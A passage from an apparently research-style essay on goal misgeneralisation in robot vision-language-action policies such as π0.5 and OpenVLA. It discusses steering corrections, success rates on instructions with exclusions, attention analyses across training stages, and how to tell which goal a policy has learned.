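Blocking the direct route made almost no difference in the original scenes, where π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts. The policy could therefore find a moved object some of the time, but information from the direct route pulled the arm back to the familiar place. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a correction that they apply while the robot is moving:

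new movement direction = v + a × v_g − v_d

Here v is the policy's usual prediction, v_g is the part that disappears when the route through the image is blocked, v_d is the part that disappears when the direct route is blocked, and a sets how much to amplify v_g. Without further training, this raised the share of attempts that reached the object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%, on the whole Object suite with swapped positions.

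π0.5 meets Shah and colleagues' requirement of retained capability in many of these failures, since the correction brought out the skill without even the extra tuning that their definition allows. In the remaining cases, the skill may be missing. It may also be missing in π0, which never reached the moved object with either route blocked.

Calling the old position π0.5's goal is only one way to describe its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to choose which goals to consider and how likely each is beforehand, and a policy that knows ten tasks could equally be ten routines and a switch between them. The edits to OpenVLA don't show which description is right, because they switched the robot from one practised task to another. One test would be to take the ketchup out of the gripper halfway to the basket. If the arm goes back for it, the policy is pursuing the ketchup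 in a sense that matters to a user. If the arm carries on empty-handed, the policy is closer to replaying a routine. The distinction also matters for safety. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

### Whether pretraining or later training is at fault

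Another objection is that the policies do follow the wrong cue, but because of narrow fine-tuning rather than pretraining. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. It tested instructions that exclude something, such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". The table gives π0.5's success rates on the paper's simulated benchmark, where the robot had to complete the task without breaking the restriction.

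| Version of π0.5 | Ordinary instructions | Instructions with an exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on ordinary instructions | 92.8% | 2.6% |
| Also fine-tuned on demonstrations with exclusions | 91.4% | 88.6% |
| Small added layers trained without new demonstrations | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, with a vision-language model rewriting each instruction | 71.6% | 55.7% |

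The added layers changed how the policy processed the instruction but left its original weights, including those that produce the movements, unchanged. Since success rose from 2.6% to 88.5%, the policy already had the skill to move the right objects. On a real robot, the same method raised success with exclusions from 31 to 222 of 250 trials. However, the researchers trained these layers for a set of exclusions chosen in advance, so these results don't show that the policy would understand a new exclusion.

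These failures come partly from the pretrained models. According to Li and colleagues, vision-language models also have trouble with negation. Even after Qwen3-VL, with 2 billion parameters, rewrote the instructions, many exclusions were still misunderstood. *APT* trains movement before language to protect what the backbone learned from the web, but it succeeded with only 8.2% of the exclusions.

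A model can lose the link between an object's name and the object before narrow fine-tuning begins. Zhang and colleagues measured attention at each stage of training. In PaliGemma, the web-pretrained model behind π0 and π0.5, the tokens for an object's name attended to the object even after it had moved. π0 lost this ability during its broad robot training, before it was fine-tuned on LIBERO. π0.5 kept it through both stages, but it learned LIBERO's familiar places during fine-tuning, because only those demonstrations contain them.

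Even if fine-tuning caused every failure, success on unseen objects would not show which goal the finished policy had learned. A good pretrained backbone is a reason to favour the instruction rule before the test, perhaps reasonably at odds of 100 to 1. Twenty successful grasps of an octopus on its own would leave those odds unchanged. If the gripper then reached for the ketchup in two trials where the person had asked for the octopus, the odds would become 324 to 100 in favour of the scene rule.
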